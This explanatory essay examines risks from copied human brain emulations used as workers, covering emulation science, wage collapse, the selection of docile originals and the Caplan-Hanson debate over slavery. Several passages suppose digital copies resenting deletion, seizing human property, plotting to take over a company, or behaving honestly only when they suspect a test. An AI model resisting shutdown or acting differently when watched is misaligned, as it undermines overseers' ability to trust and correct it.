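# Risks from human-like digital minds copied and used as workers

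## What are human-like digital minds, and how close are they?

A human-like digital mind is software whose motives, reasoning and social behaviour are close to a person's. Writers most often discuss emulations, which engineers would make by scanning a particular human brain and running a working model of it on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson calls these emulations "ems", and nobody has made one.

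Suppose a company makes a digital model of a good engineer's mind. She is conscientious, likes her colleagues, and would like to run a department one day. The company saves the model as a file, starts ten thousand copies from it, and hires them out. On the first morning, every copy remembers the same childhood and the same degree. By evening they have begun to differ, because each has spent the day with a different client. They still have her human goals, but no engineer has ever been in their position. Much of the economy may come to depend on them, and somebody else owns the machines they run on.

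Could workers like these together do great harm without malice, through ordinary motives such as ambition, loyalty and self-justification? Would they be safer or more dangerous than alien minds, meaning artificial minds whose goals and ways of thinking were not inherited from human psychology?

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, recommend the brain as a model for safe AI, partly because people are the only generally intelligent agents we know of and they can cooperate. But they concede that a naive copy of the brain would also reproduce its faults, including war, favouritism and openness to manipulation. They do not think that copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, would solve the problem, since even identical twins, who share their genes, can lead very different lives.

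### From a brain to a worker

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines whole brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. In other words, the model has to do what the brain does, and for the same underlying reasons. There is large disagreement about how much detail is needed, and nobody knows the answer. Neurons and their connections may be enough, or a faithful copy may also need hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and individual proteins. A model that left out something important might be less human than it seemed and pose dangers of its own.

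To copy a person's brain, researchers would first record the activity of her neurons while she is alive, because they cannot tell from a wiring diagram alone how strongly the cells drive one another, and because they will later need recordings to check the model against. With present methods, they can scan the brain only after death, so she would die before any copy of her existed. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the brain's wiring down to individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

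Next, modellers turn the map into equations. The simplest common scheme, "leaky integrate-and-fire", treats a neuron's charge like water in a leaky container. Input raises the level, and the neuron fires when the level reaches a threshold. The most detailed schemes track the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Synapses of fixed strength are easier to model than synapses that change with use, but a mind with only fixed synapses could not form lasting memories. Modellers then adjust the unknown quantities until the simulated firing matches the recordings.

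Running the model takes a large computer, though perhaps not an extraordinary one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that matching the brain's competence in a brain-like way takes about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second. A faithful copy of one person's brain could need much more computing power.

An employer also needs some way to give the emulation work. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses "digital people" chiefly to mean detailed simulations of specific people that react to virtual events just as those people would. His *Digital People FAQ*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes a virtual office with a virtual screen and keyboard. A fairly crude office would be enough for most remote work, and the worker could join video calls with a simulated face and voice. For physical jobs, cameras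 and microphones could feed signals to the emulation, which would send movement commands to a robot.

Imitation is another route to a human-like mind, and it needs no scan. AI companies train language models on vast amounts of human writing to continue a text as people would. A developer can also try to imitate one person by training a model on her letters or diary. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a diary. It may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but the diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will probably make up something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

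This matters for a workforce of copies because an imitation is most reliable in situations like those in its training data, and data from a person's life, such as a diary, doesn't cover being one of ten thousand identical employees.

### What software adds to a human mind

For Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, digital immortality is "small potatoes" beside the other consequences of turning people into software. In the engineer's case the new possibilities would look like this:

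- Copying: a client wants a bridge design checked by Friday, so on Tuesday the company starts five hundred more of her.
- Saving and restoring: a copy finishes a project bitter and exhausted, and the company returns her to the state she was in on her first morning, with no memory of the project.
- Deletion: a contract ends, and the company erases the copy along with everything she learned on it.
- Changes of speed: on fast hardware she does a year's design work in a week, and on slow hardware she lives cheaply in retirement.
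- Editing: an operator weakens her wish for promotion, or her doubts about a client.

These features matter more in combination than individually. Karnofsky imagines someone making hundreds of copies of himself to try different approaches to a problem, then keeping the most successful copy and duplicating it many times. Cheap copying would also affect wages. Whoever controls the server would have a kind of power that no employer or government has had. Karnofsky gives the example of a ruler who programs a virtual society to reset to an earlier state whenever someone else is about to take charge.

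Editing belongs on the list, but it would be harder than copying. Copying a file requires no understanding of what is in it, whereas making a person slightly less ambitious without changing anything else requires a theory of how her brain produces ambition, which neuroscience lacks. Owners could probably copy emulated workers long before they could make more than crude edits to them.

### Where things stand in late 2026

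The difficulty rises steeply with the size of the brain. The table draws on Zanichelli and colleagues, who surveyed the field in 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map at the level of synapses | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, several individuals | Reproduce basic behaviours such as crawling |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole brain | Predict activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
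| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Reproduce some activity in patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Show that a network of human size can run at all |

That human sample is about 0.00007% of a brain. Software found some 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it, but people had fully checked only 104 cells in the original release, spending more than three and a half hours on each. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take around 150 million working years, so researchers are counting on automation. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, one human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion.

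Money and automation might eventually make it possible to map a human brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living one will always be impossible, because of physical limits and not just inadequate instruments. Anyone who wants to emulate a person will therefore have to infer how her neurons behave mostly from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably even in small animals. If any single problem determines when the first human is emulated, it is probably this one.

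Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., September 2026) reports a simulation the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a Chinese supercomputer. It sustained about 24 times the number of operations in Carlsmith's estimate. But the team derived the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot resolve single synapses, and the program regenerates connections by calculation instead of storing them all, so the simulation does not contain any person's memories.

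In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video in which a virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean dust from its antennae and then eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team joined an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to an existing simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, and a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body steer the fly.

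Much of the rest does not come from the brain model. Eon's engineers set the links between brain and body by hand. The walking comes from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. The simulated vision has little effect on what the fly does. Hunger and other internal states are "largely missing", and so is learning, without which a digital engineer could not remember a meeting from that morning.

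Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered the video with a control experiment. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team used deep reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to connect the roundworm's wiring to a virtual fly's body. The fly walked, so a realistic gait is poor evidence that the right brain is controlling the body. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

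The earlier, bodiless brain model that Eon built on provides better evidence. Shiu and other researchers had fitted only one free parameter, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, right. So a wiring map carries information about what a brain will do, at least for simple and largely inborn behaviour. Researchers don't know how much it carries about a person's character or skills.

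Once a brain map is published, other people can quickly reuse it, as has already happened with a fly's. In September 2026 researchers published a map of a male fly's central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons, compared with 139,255 in the female brain that Eon used. *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a blog post by the company Nexithon Technologies, reports that within days hobbyists were running the map inside video games such as *Minecraft* and *Doom*.

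The organisers of Stanford University's project, announced on 2 November 2026, speak of a "digital twin" of the human brain, but the project is further from a human emulation than that term suggests. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that they plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or some 140 hours each. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) says that scanners record volunteers from outside the skull while they watch, listen, remember and talk, and that the team trains one predictive model on everyone's recordings.

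This approach imitates brain signals as well as behaviour. The finer of the two scanning methods resolves about a millimetre, but the cubic millimetre of human cortex in the table held thousands of neurons. The team hopes that a model matching both the recordings and the behaviour will recover detail that the scanners miss, which is a bold hypothesis. If it is correct, the project would yield a better account of how human brains in general respond, and the plan does not call for copying any one volunteer.

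Forecasts are therefore imprecise. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, puts a coarse mouse twin five years away, a primate twin ten, and a functional twin of the human brain twenty. When Karnofsky wrote, he thought neuroscience was nowhere near producing digital people, and he expected them within decades only because advanced AI might speed up research so much. If he is right, digital workers that are unlike humans, or only partly like them, will come before emulated humans, which do not yet exist. In a sense such workers are already here. AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, already do long software jobs, and researchers have begun to test how far they behave like human staff.

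### Behaviour and consciousness

Karnofsky thinks the engineer's copies would have conscious experiences, and argues from a thought experiment in which one of his own neurons is replaced with a device that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. He would behave exactly as before, and he could not notice a change, because noticing would alter what he said and did. The rest of his neurons could then be replaced one by one, and the whole network finally moved out of his skull and into a computer, without him noticing his experience fade at any step.

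The weak point is that his reports cannot show that the experience survived. If the devices reproduce every output, he will report vivid experience whether or not he has any. Karnofsky therefore also needs the premise that a person could not be so completely wrong about his own mind. Many philosophers would accept that premise, though he acknowledges that not all would.

The arguments about risk do not depend on whether digital minds are conscious. An ambitious copy who plans to take over the company would have the same plan and the same chance of success either way. Karnofsky observes that digital people without consciousness would be just as productive and numerous, and would still try to build societies around their values. They would also believe they are conscious, because the people they were copied from believe it. A copy who thinks of herself as a person may resent the threat of deletion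 as a person would, and act on that resentment.

Whether the copies are conscious determines whether they can suffer. If they are conscious, forcing ten thousand copied engineers to work under threat of deletion wrongs ten thousand people, and some obvious safety measures, such as erasing any copy that behaves suspiciously, do serious harm. If they are not, the only victims to consider are the people and animals outside the computer. A company that resets an exhausted copy to her first morning of work could be destroying months of somebody's life or just maintaining software, and it could not tell which from anything she said.

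## What happens to wages and numbers when workers can be copied?

The company profits from starting another copy of the engineer as long as the copy earns more than she costs to run. But each new copy competes with those already at work, so the price of an hour of her time falls. The company, or a rival with an equally good engineer on file, has no reason to stop adding copies until her pay is close to the subsistence wage, which for an emulation just covers hardware and power.

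In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who is indifferent to having copies of herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy, who would start with no possessions. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which depends mostly on what the copy could earn. The copy doesn't need savings, because a lender can buy her hardware and collect the debt from her wages. Even if most lawyers refuse such offers, the few who accept will keep copying themselves until pay falls to the lowest amount that any of them will work for. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of the same person.

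Hanson's explanation for rising wages, quoted in Econlib (2009), is that economies have grown faster than people could raise and train more workers. That limit has given ordinary workers' wages some protection, but it wouldn't apply to copies, which start out as trained adults.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once engineers had scanned a thousand people and found a thousand useful small adjustments to their minds. In an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he divides an emulation's wage into hardware costs, a share of training costs, and whatever extra it takes to bring two productive emulations into the same trade, so that competition from the second limits what the first can charge. Training adds very little to the wage when many copies share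 its cost. A $200,000 legal education spread over a million copies comes to 20 cents each.

Hanson thought the copies would not mind being many and poor, since they would have chosen it, much as parents accept the expense of children. In a mailing-list exchange with Hanson in 2000, Hal Finney objected that each upload who copies herself also lowers the pay of all the others. That seems right, and it weakens Hanson's argument. A lawyer who decides not to copy herself still loses her income if her competitors copy themselves, so they may all end up with a result that none of them wanted.

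### A worked example

The following model is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast. Let output be

Y = A·K<sup>α</sup>·L<sup>1−α</sup>

where K is capital (land, buildings and machines, leaving aside the computers that run the copies), L is the number of workers, whether human or copied, A is the level of technology, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output, which is (1−α)·Y/L. With K and A fixed, the wage therefore varies as L<sup>−α</sup>: more workers share the same capital, and each adds less.

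Suppose α is 1/3 and running a copy costs a tenth of today's wage. Copying stays profitable until the wage falls to that level. Because the wage is inversely proportional to the cube root of L, L must rise a thousandfold for the wage to fall tenfold.

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of workers | 1,000 times as many |
| Output | 100 times as much |
| Wage of each worker | One tenth |
| Total wages | 100 times as much |
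| Income of capital owners | 100 times as much |

Two thirds of output still goes to wages, as before, but the copies' wages pay for their hardware and power. The results depend heavily on the inputs. If a copy cost a hundredth of today's wage, the workforce would grow a millionfold and output ten-thousandfold. If α were 1/2, a hundredfold increase in workers would cut the wage tenfold.

Employers could also lower the cost itself. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per working hour as one who also rests for sixteen, so he expects most emulated workers to be short-lived. In the illustration, cutting the cost by another factor of three would multiply the workforce by a further 27.

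The world does not yet have nearly enough hardware for this. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. At Carlsmith's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> for each brain, that could run ten million emulations, far fewer than the several trillion needed for a workforce a thousand times the size of today's. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, suggests that there may nonetheless be enough effective computing power for a trillion digital minds by the time anyone creates the first. It also suggests that capital might limit further growth after that.

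### When capital can grow

The weakest assumption in the illustration is that capital stays fixed. Capital earning a hundred times its old return would attract a great deal of investment. If capital grew tenfold and the number of workers stayed the same, wages would roughly double, which is more or less how people in industrial countries became rich. But when workers can be copied, employers have a reason to start more copies whenever the wage rises above the cost of a copy. The workforce would then also grow tenfold and wages would fall back to where they were, so the extra capital would lead to more workers without making any of them better off. Wages could stay high only if investors built other capital faster than they built computers for copies.

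This is also why Hanson expects such fast growth. Factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, and he thinks the economy might double every few weeks. One of his reasons, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a 2016 review on the blog Econlib, is that some 3D printers can make about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks.

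Caplan calls Hanson's prediction that the economy would double monthly his "single craziest claim". He says zoning rules alone could slow construction, and in a rejoinder on Econlib (2016) he adds that faster growth runs into more obstacles, which people must overcome ever more quickly. Even assuming emulations exist, he gives monthly doubling a one-in-a-million chance. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry, and that a city or nation that cleared the obstacles first might dominate the world.

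*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a middle estimate. It starts from humanoid robots that cost about $100,000 each and perhaps $25,000 a year to run, and calculates that a robot population that paid for its own expansion could double in months. Fast growth in one product doesn't show that the whole economy could grow as fast, though, and Caplan is probably right that a doubling time of a few weeks is too short. Whoever is right about the speed, wages would fall if copies multiplied faster than the capital they work with.

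### When copies are imperfect substitutes

Early emulations would lack bodies, so Hanson thought in 1994 that janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an early growth model by Hanson, computers at first do only the jobs that suit them best, which raises human wages because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Wages fall later, when computers take over most jobs.

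In a version of the illustration that shows the first stage, half the workers do office work and half do physical work, and capital and each group receive a third of income. If copies can do only office work, the office workforce grows about 32-fold before office pay falls to a tenth of its original level. Output roughly triples, and so does the pay of physical workers. Even if all the displaced office workers retrained as plumbers and carers, physical work would pay about 2.2 times its original level. Physical workers keep this gain until robot bodies become cheap.

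*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* argues that people could keep a share of income for a long time if perception and movement stay very costly to automate, and indefinitely if computing power has an upper limit. This is less reassuring about emulations than about AI, because an emulation would have the human brain's skill with physical objects and would mainly need a good enough body.

Hanson also assumed that emulations would arrive before comparable AI. He told io9 that at the rate of progress his former colleagues reported, AI would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas. That estimate now looks too long, since AI agents already do long software jobs. The argument about wages applies to any worker that owners can copy, including an AI agent. But if agents do the engineer's job for less than it costs to run her, nobody will run ten thousand copies of her, and the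 population explosion will be of AI agents, whose minds are less human than hers.

### Who gains and who loses?

In the illustration, the economy grows a hundredfold. Income from land, buildings and machines grows by the same factor, while wages fall by nine tenths. A household would need only a little capital to be better off. One that had earned $49,500 a year in wages and $500 from shares in the whole economy would then earn $4,950 in wages and $50,000 from shares.

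Hanson therefore advised workers in 1994 to diversify, and even to sell a fraction of their future wages in exchange for shares. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models workers who save out of their pay. In the model, enough investment in capital can keep labour income up, but on paths to full automation where labour income disappears, workers' saving disappears too. A worker who has invested nothing by then has no obvious way to acquire capital.

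The economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about pay. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. In the model, a person's wage tends towards the value of the computing power needed to replace her. Labour's share of income tends towards zero and most income goes to the computers' owners, but total human wages end up no lower than before AI.

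In his proof, he imagines moving a representative group of workers into a zone without AI, where they produce things in the old way and earn their old wages. If the economy is already efficient, moving them cannot increase output, so they must already produce and earn at least as much outside the zone.

The proof fails if the workers in the zone also need something else that is scarce, such as land, because they would have to bid for it against the AI economy. Wages fall in the illustration for the same reason, with fixed capital as the scarce input. Restrepo thinks the problem is limited, since AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He also shows that wages and rents taken together would still rise, though this is little help to tenants, who pay rent rather than receive it. Barnett (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that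 once machines can substitute for people in every task, including new ones, pay could fall below what a person needs to survive. An emulation could still live on that pay if it covered her electricity.

Hanson expects labour's share of income to rise, which seems to contradict Restrepo. They differ mostly in how they classify an emulation's pay, which Hanson counts as wages and Restrepo would count as income from computers.

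### Are shareholders safe?

Caplan accepts that wages would collapse but argues that this wouldn't be bad for biological humans, because they would start out owning everything. He says that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginalised, even if few of them ran companies. Similarly, he sees no reason to pity the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling the cars.

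He has a strong case on income alone, at least for people who own shares. But General Motors' shareholders can rely on courts and police to protect their property, and in Hanson's economy copies would probably do most of that work too. Caplan acknowledges this problem. Hanson's emulations run so fast that they live through millennia in one calendar year. Caplan calculates that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40% a year.

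The 0.5% is invented, and Caplan's calculation assumes that each generation carries the same risk, independent of what came before. That may be wrong, because property rights that survive the first few generations could become harder to overturn. Still, his figures imply about a hundred generations a year, so even a risk one-tenth as large would compound to the same 40% in a decade.

Hanson gives reasons why the copies might not rob humans or revolt against them. They would keep their own savings in the same legal and financial system, and retired emulations would be as exposed to theft as humans. In 1994 he compared a revolt by uploads to short people rising up against tall people. Short people could do it, but they have tall friends and might be the next victims of the precedent. He thought the comparison would hold only if uploads lived and traded among everyone else, and he warned against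 taxing them heavily or treating them as property. In his reply to Caplan he calls the survival of human wealth "a reasonable hope" and says that he can predict little beyond the first year or two. The shareholders' wealth would therefore depend on the goodwill, or at least the caution, of workers who pay them rent and earn almost nothing.

### A minimum wage for copies

A government could try to prevent this by setting a minimum wage. In the illustration, a minimum of half today's wage would limit growth to eightfold for the workforce and fourfold for output. A neighbouring country without the rule would get the hundredfold increase, and Hanson's first objection is that strict jurisdictions would therefore lose out to lax ones.

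Hanson's second objection is that employers would cheat. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he supposes that an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100. Anyone with a stolen or secret copy could then keep the $90 difference. He cites the economist Paul Krugman's argument that Russian landowners bound peasants to the land when labour became scarce, because forcing a man to work is worthwhile only if hiring a free man would cost much more than the forced worker's keep. He concludes that letting wages fall would protect emulations from slavery better than a legal minimum, which authorities could enforce only by inspecting everything that might contain a computer.

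How persuasive this argument is depends on the hardware. If a copy needs a rack of machines with its own cooling, inspectors could look for large electricity bills. They would have little chance of finding a copy that fits on a desktop computer and sends out its work as text. Hanson concedes that strong worldwide coordination could limit copying, but says it would require strong surveillance. In 1994 he preferred taxing uploads and giving the money to those who lost their wages, though he admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich.

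### Small advantages at subsistence

Low pay also affects which minds exist. Suppose a copy costs $100 a week to run, and one copy produces 3% more than average while another produces 3% less. If an average week's work sells for $1,000, both are very profitable, and an owner might keep both. If it sells for $102, the first brings in about $105 and the second about $99. Lenders will finance more copies of the first, and the owner will shut down the second.

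Hanson estimates that pay could be up to four times the cost of hardware, a wider margin than this. But lenders would still prefer the better return, and he expects the thousand most productive families of copies to earn most of the world's wages.

The 3% could come from a worker's values rather than talent. Hanson thinks selection would favour people who value life even when it is hard and who will work for the least, and that investors would speed this up by looking for candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values". Wanting many copies of oneself would not be enough, because a family that copied too freely would run out of money. The winners would be those whose motives led them to earn, save and expand. If ambition makes engineers slightly more productive, ambitious engineers will soon become more common. They could displace an engineer who spends two unpaid hours a week checking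 whether a client's bridge is safe, even if nobody decides to get rid of careful engineers.

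## Who would be copied, and would they obey?

Competition can favour one engineer over another only if somebody has scanned both, and very few people may be scanned. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, reports his estimate of a few hundred originals, or perhaps a thousand, for a population that could reach trillions. With a thousand originals and a trillion workers, the average original would have a billion copies, who would share her flaws, such as cutting corners when tired.

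In *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines Google filling a thousand programming jobs by copying one very clever, hard-working person a thousand times. A thousand ordinary programmers would probably include a few who would refuse a dishonest instruction and one or two who would report it. The thousand copies might all refuse it or all obey it. Caplan (2016) thinks Hanson's entire forecast "hinges on which people get emulated", and that there is no standard academic theory of who they would be.

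### What employers would look for

Hanson expects the copied people to be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions. They would be clever, calm, agreeable and conscientious, and might work twelve hours a day. Caplan, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, replies that the most productive people he knows are nothing like that, and asks Caplan to name any workers who are.

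There is little historical evidence to settle this. Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* reports that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves with artisan skills and for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, but Hanson found no data on docility. Personality researchers link docility to agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but they link it more strongly to neuroticism, which does not help in most jobs.

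Those links hold only on average, though, and an employer who can copy people needs only one exception. Suppose one engineer in a thousand is skilled enough, one in a thousand is docile enough, and the two traits are unrelated. Twenty million engineers would then include about twenty with both. If docility were ten times rarer among the best engineers, there would still be about two. The first employers would have far fewer people to choose from, because scanning would kill the original and few engineers would volunteer.

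An original must also accept what will happen to her copies, including deletion. Most people might be horrified, but Alexander points out that this would hardly matter if employers could copy the 1% who don't mind.

Employers could test copies directly instead of relying on interviews. Caplan suggests starting a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and seeing what they achieve. The owner would then know what to demand of every later copy. An owner could test obedience the same way, for instance by leaving a copy alone with what looks like an unguarded bank account. Because the copies start out identical, a few dozen trials would be good evidence of how the next ten thousand would behave.

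A clever copy will suspect that she is being tested. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality. He thinks this would make them especially loyal in unusual situations, since any such situation might be a test. But the same suspicion makes the tests less informative, because a copy who passes up a chance to steal money may be honest or may think somebody is watching.

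### Copies made for one task

Hanson calls the short-lived workers who save on hardware "spurs". Spurs start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by the end of it. Many of their tasks would take about an hour, and whatever they learn is lost when they end.

Alexander describes how a hospital could save a digital surgeon's state after a night's sleep, start a copy from it, let her operate until she tires, then delete her and start another, so that no patient is treated by a tired surgeon. In another example, a company gives one copy a permanent holiday and each morning makes a thousand copies of her, who work for twenty-four hours and are then deleted. Every worker would remember a life of almost constant leisure, even though 99.9% of the copies would be working.

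Whether a short-lived copy dies when it ends depends on what survival requires. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of such a copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. Suppose an engineer starts a copy of herself at nine o'clock to check a drawing, and the copy ends at ten. The original engineer loses nothing she ever had, but the copy has had an hour of thoughts that nobody will continue. The copy loses only that hour if survival just requires someone with her character and nearly all her memories to go on, but she dies if it requires her own stream of experience to continue.

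Knowing all the facts about the copying would not settle which of these views is right. On the first view, the loss grows with time. An hour spent on a drawing is a small loss, but a copy who has worked for three months may have made friends and changed her mind about what she wants, and it would be much harder to call her deletion forgetting.

Alexander thinks that whether ending a copy is really only forgetting is "almost irrelevant" to predicting what will happen. Some people will sincerely believe that it is, and they will volunteer. This makes the practice likely, even though their willingness doesn't make it harmless.

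*Reason*'s reviewer doubts that short-lived copies would accept deletion, since each would be a fully aware person with an identity of her own. He also acknowledges that they might have no choice, because employers would give them only the time and computing power that the task needs, which leaves little for planning an escape. But employers could not control a copy by threatening to delete her if she will be deleted at five o'clock whatever she does. They would have to rely on other threats, on her professional pride, or on her loyalty to the copies who continue.

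### Caplan's case that most copies would be slaves

In June and July 2016 Caplan and Hanson argued on their blogs about how owners would treat emulations. Caplan eventually set out his reasoning in five steps:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, and neither would their legal systems.
2. Humans would at first decide whom to copy and what situation each copy wakes up in, so slavery would be open to any owner who wanted it.
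3. Apart from law and morality, an owner's only reason to treat workers well is that he doesn't know what they are capable of, especially if he has picked docile ones.
4. Trial copies would tell him what they are capable of.
5. Kindness would cost more and more as the economy grew, and workers chosen for docility would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

He concludes that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves "with little human personality".

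Caplan explains the third step in his rejoinder on Econlib. He imagines an owner who threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the ninetieth percentile, and who must then kill nine slaves in ten. An owner who doesn't know what each slave can do will keep punishing people who have done their best, so he offers some rewards as well. An owner of copies would know what each one can do, and Caplan calls these "ideal conditions" for ruling by threat.

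This is less convincing for skilled work than for picking cotton. Trials can establish that the engineer is able to check a bridge design in three days, but not that she checked a particular design properly. An owner would discover a bad check by paying someone else to repeat the work, or when the bridge failed.

Caplan expects people to have little sympathy for emulations and to treat them worse than animals, more like characters in a video game. His evidence is the television series *The Twilight Zone*, in which attitudes change at once when someone who looks human turns out to be a machine. Fiction is weak evidence for how people would treat an emulation who works alongside them and remembers a childhood.

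Hanson makes a better argument for the other side in *Caplan Debate Status*. The first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned would be volunteers who regard emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or somebody would have to kill them against their will. This may well protect the first generation, but it does less for their successors because, as Hanson concedes, attitudes could change. He also says that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy.

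### Hanson's answer from history

Hanson's first reply, on Overcoming Bias, was that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was strong. He later put slaves at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrects the figure for the South, where slaves made up at least a quarter of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Slaves could be the majority where the law permitted slavery and the crops suited it.

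The rest of Hanson's historical argument doesn't depend on that number. He says slave owners used different methods for different jobs. Galley rowers, miners and cotton pickers worked under close control and the threat of pain. Domestic slaves, and slaves whose work needed judgment or gave them chances for sabotage, had more freedom and could often keep some income. In southern cities, many slaves paid their owners a fixed sum or a share of what they earned. Hanson expects the harshest methods to be rare for emulations, since most would do complex jobs.

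Caplan accepts the pattern but explains it differently. He thinks owners treated domestic slaves better because they saw them every day and felt some sympathy, and treated artisans better because they couldn't tell how much the artisans could produce. If he is right, copies would lose this protection, because they might get no sympathy and their owners would know what they could do. Both explanations fit the facts the two men cite, so history doesn't settle the argument.

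Hanson and Caplan disagree most sharply about whether threats of pain would motivate workers. Hanson says such threats seem useful only for the most routine, physical work, and that they don't motivate the few hundred most productive people alive. Caplan replies that researchers have mostly studied workers who are free to quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, feared execution and quickly built a bomb. Their success shows that people can do brilliant work under threat, but not that the threat helped. The scientists also had access to stolen American designs, and the state rewarded success lavishly.

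### Would coercion pay?

Hanson also relies on the argument he used against a minimum wage, that slavery brings little profit when free workers earn barely more than their living costs. The table tests this argument, assuming that a copy costs $100 a week to run and a free copy earns the full value of her work.

| Weekly wage of a free copy | What an owner gains by not paying her | Losses that would cancel the gain |
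|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $900 | 90% of output |
| $400 | $300 | 75% of output |
| $102 | $2 | 2% of output |

The losses include the cost of guards, sabotage, escapes and half-hearted work. At $102 a week Hanson is clearly right, since a slightly sullen workforce would wipe out the gain. At $400, which matches his upper estimate for wages, slavery would stay profitable even if the workers were very sullen. It would be more profitable still in the first years of copying, before wages had fallen far, when governments would also be writing the first laws about emulations.

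Owners could also gain by making slaves work harder than free workers would. Low wages don't remove this motive and may strengthen it. If fear raised output by 3%, owners who used it would drive out those who didn't, just as a slightly more productive copy displaces her rivals, and if it lowered output by as much, free workers would displace slaves. So when wages are near subsistence, the economic question is mostly whether coercion makes skilled people work better or worse when they can't leave, and nobody has good evidence on that.

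Hanson lists reasons to think it makes them work worse, including lost motivation and greater opportunities for sabotage. He admits that watching workers and preventing escape would get easier for owners.

Caplan argues that docile slaves are also cheaper, because owners don't have to spend money on frightening them, and that slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason. Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that if owners care about docility above everything else, rebellions must be frequent and costly. If owners do get extreme docility, they lose the creativity and initiative that complex work requires. In either case, he argues, free workers would be the better bargain.

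The dilemma has a gap. Although rebellions are rare, an owner might value docility highly because they are ruinous, just as people insure their houses against fire. And if even one brilliant engineer is also docile, the owner can copy that engineer and have both qualities in every worker.

Caplan is therefore probably right that poverty would not protect the copies, and Hanson is probably right that few skilled workers would spend their days under torture. Much then depends on what counts as slavery. Hanson expects ordinary debt to be enough to keep emulations working, and he distinguishes debtors from slaves partly by their freedom to choose their jobs. He also writes that the harder it is to change jobs, the more a worker resembles a slave. A copy can't change jobs if she owes money for her hardware and her employer owns both the server and the only file she could be restored from. Her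 position would depend on whether the law gave her a right to leave, which returns to the first step of Caplan's argument.

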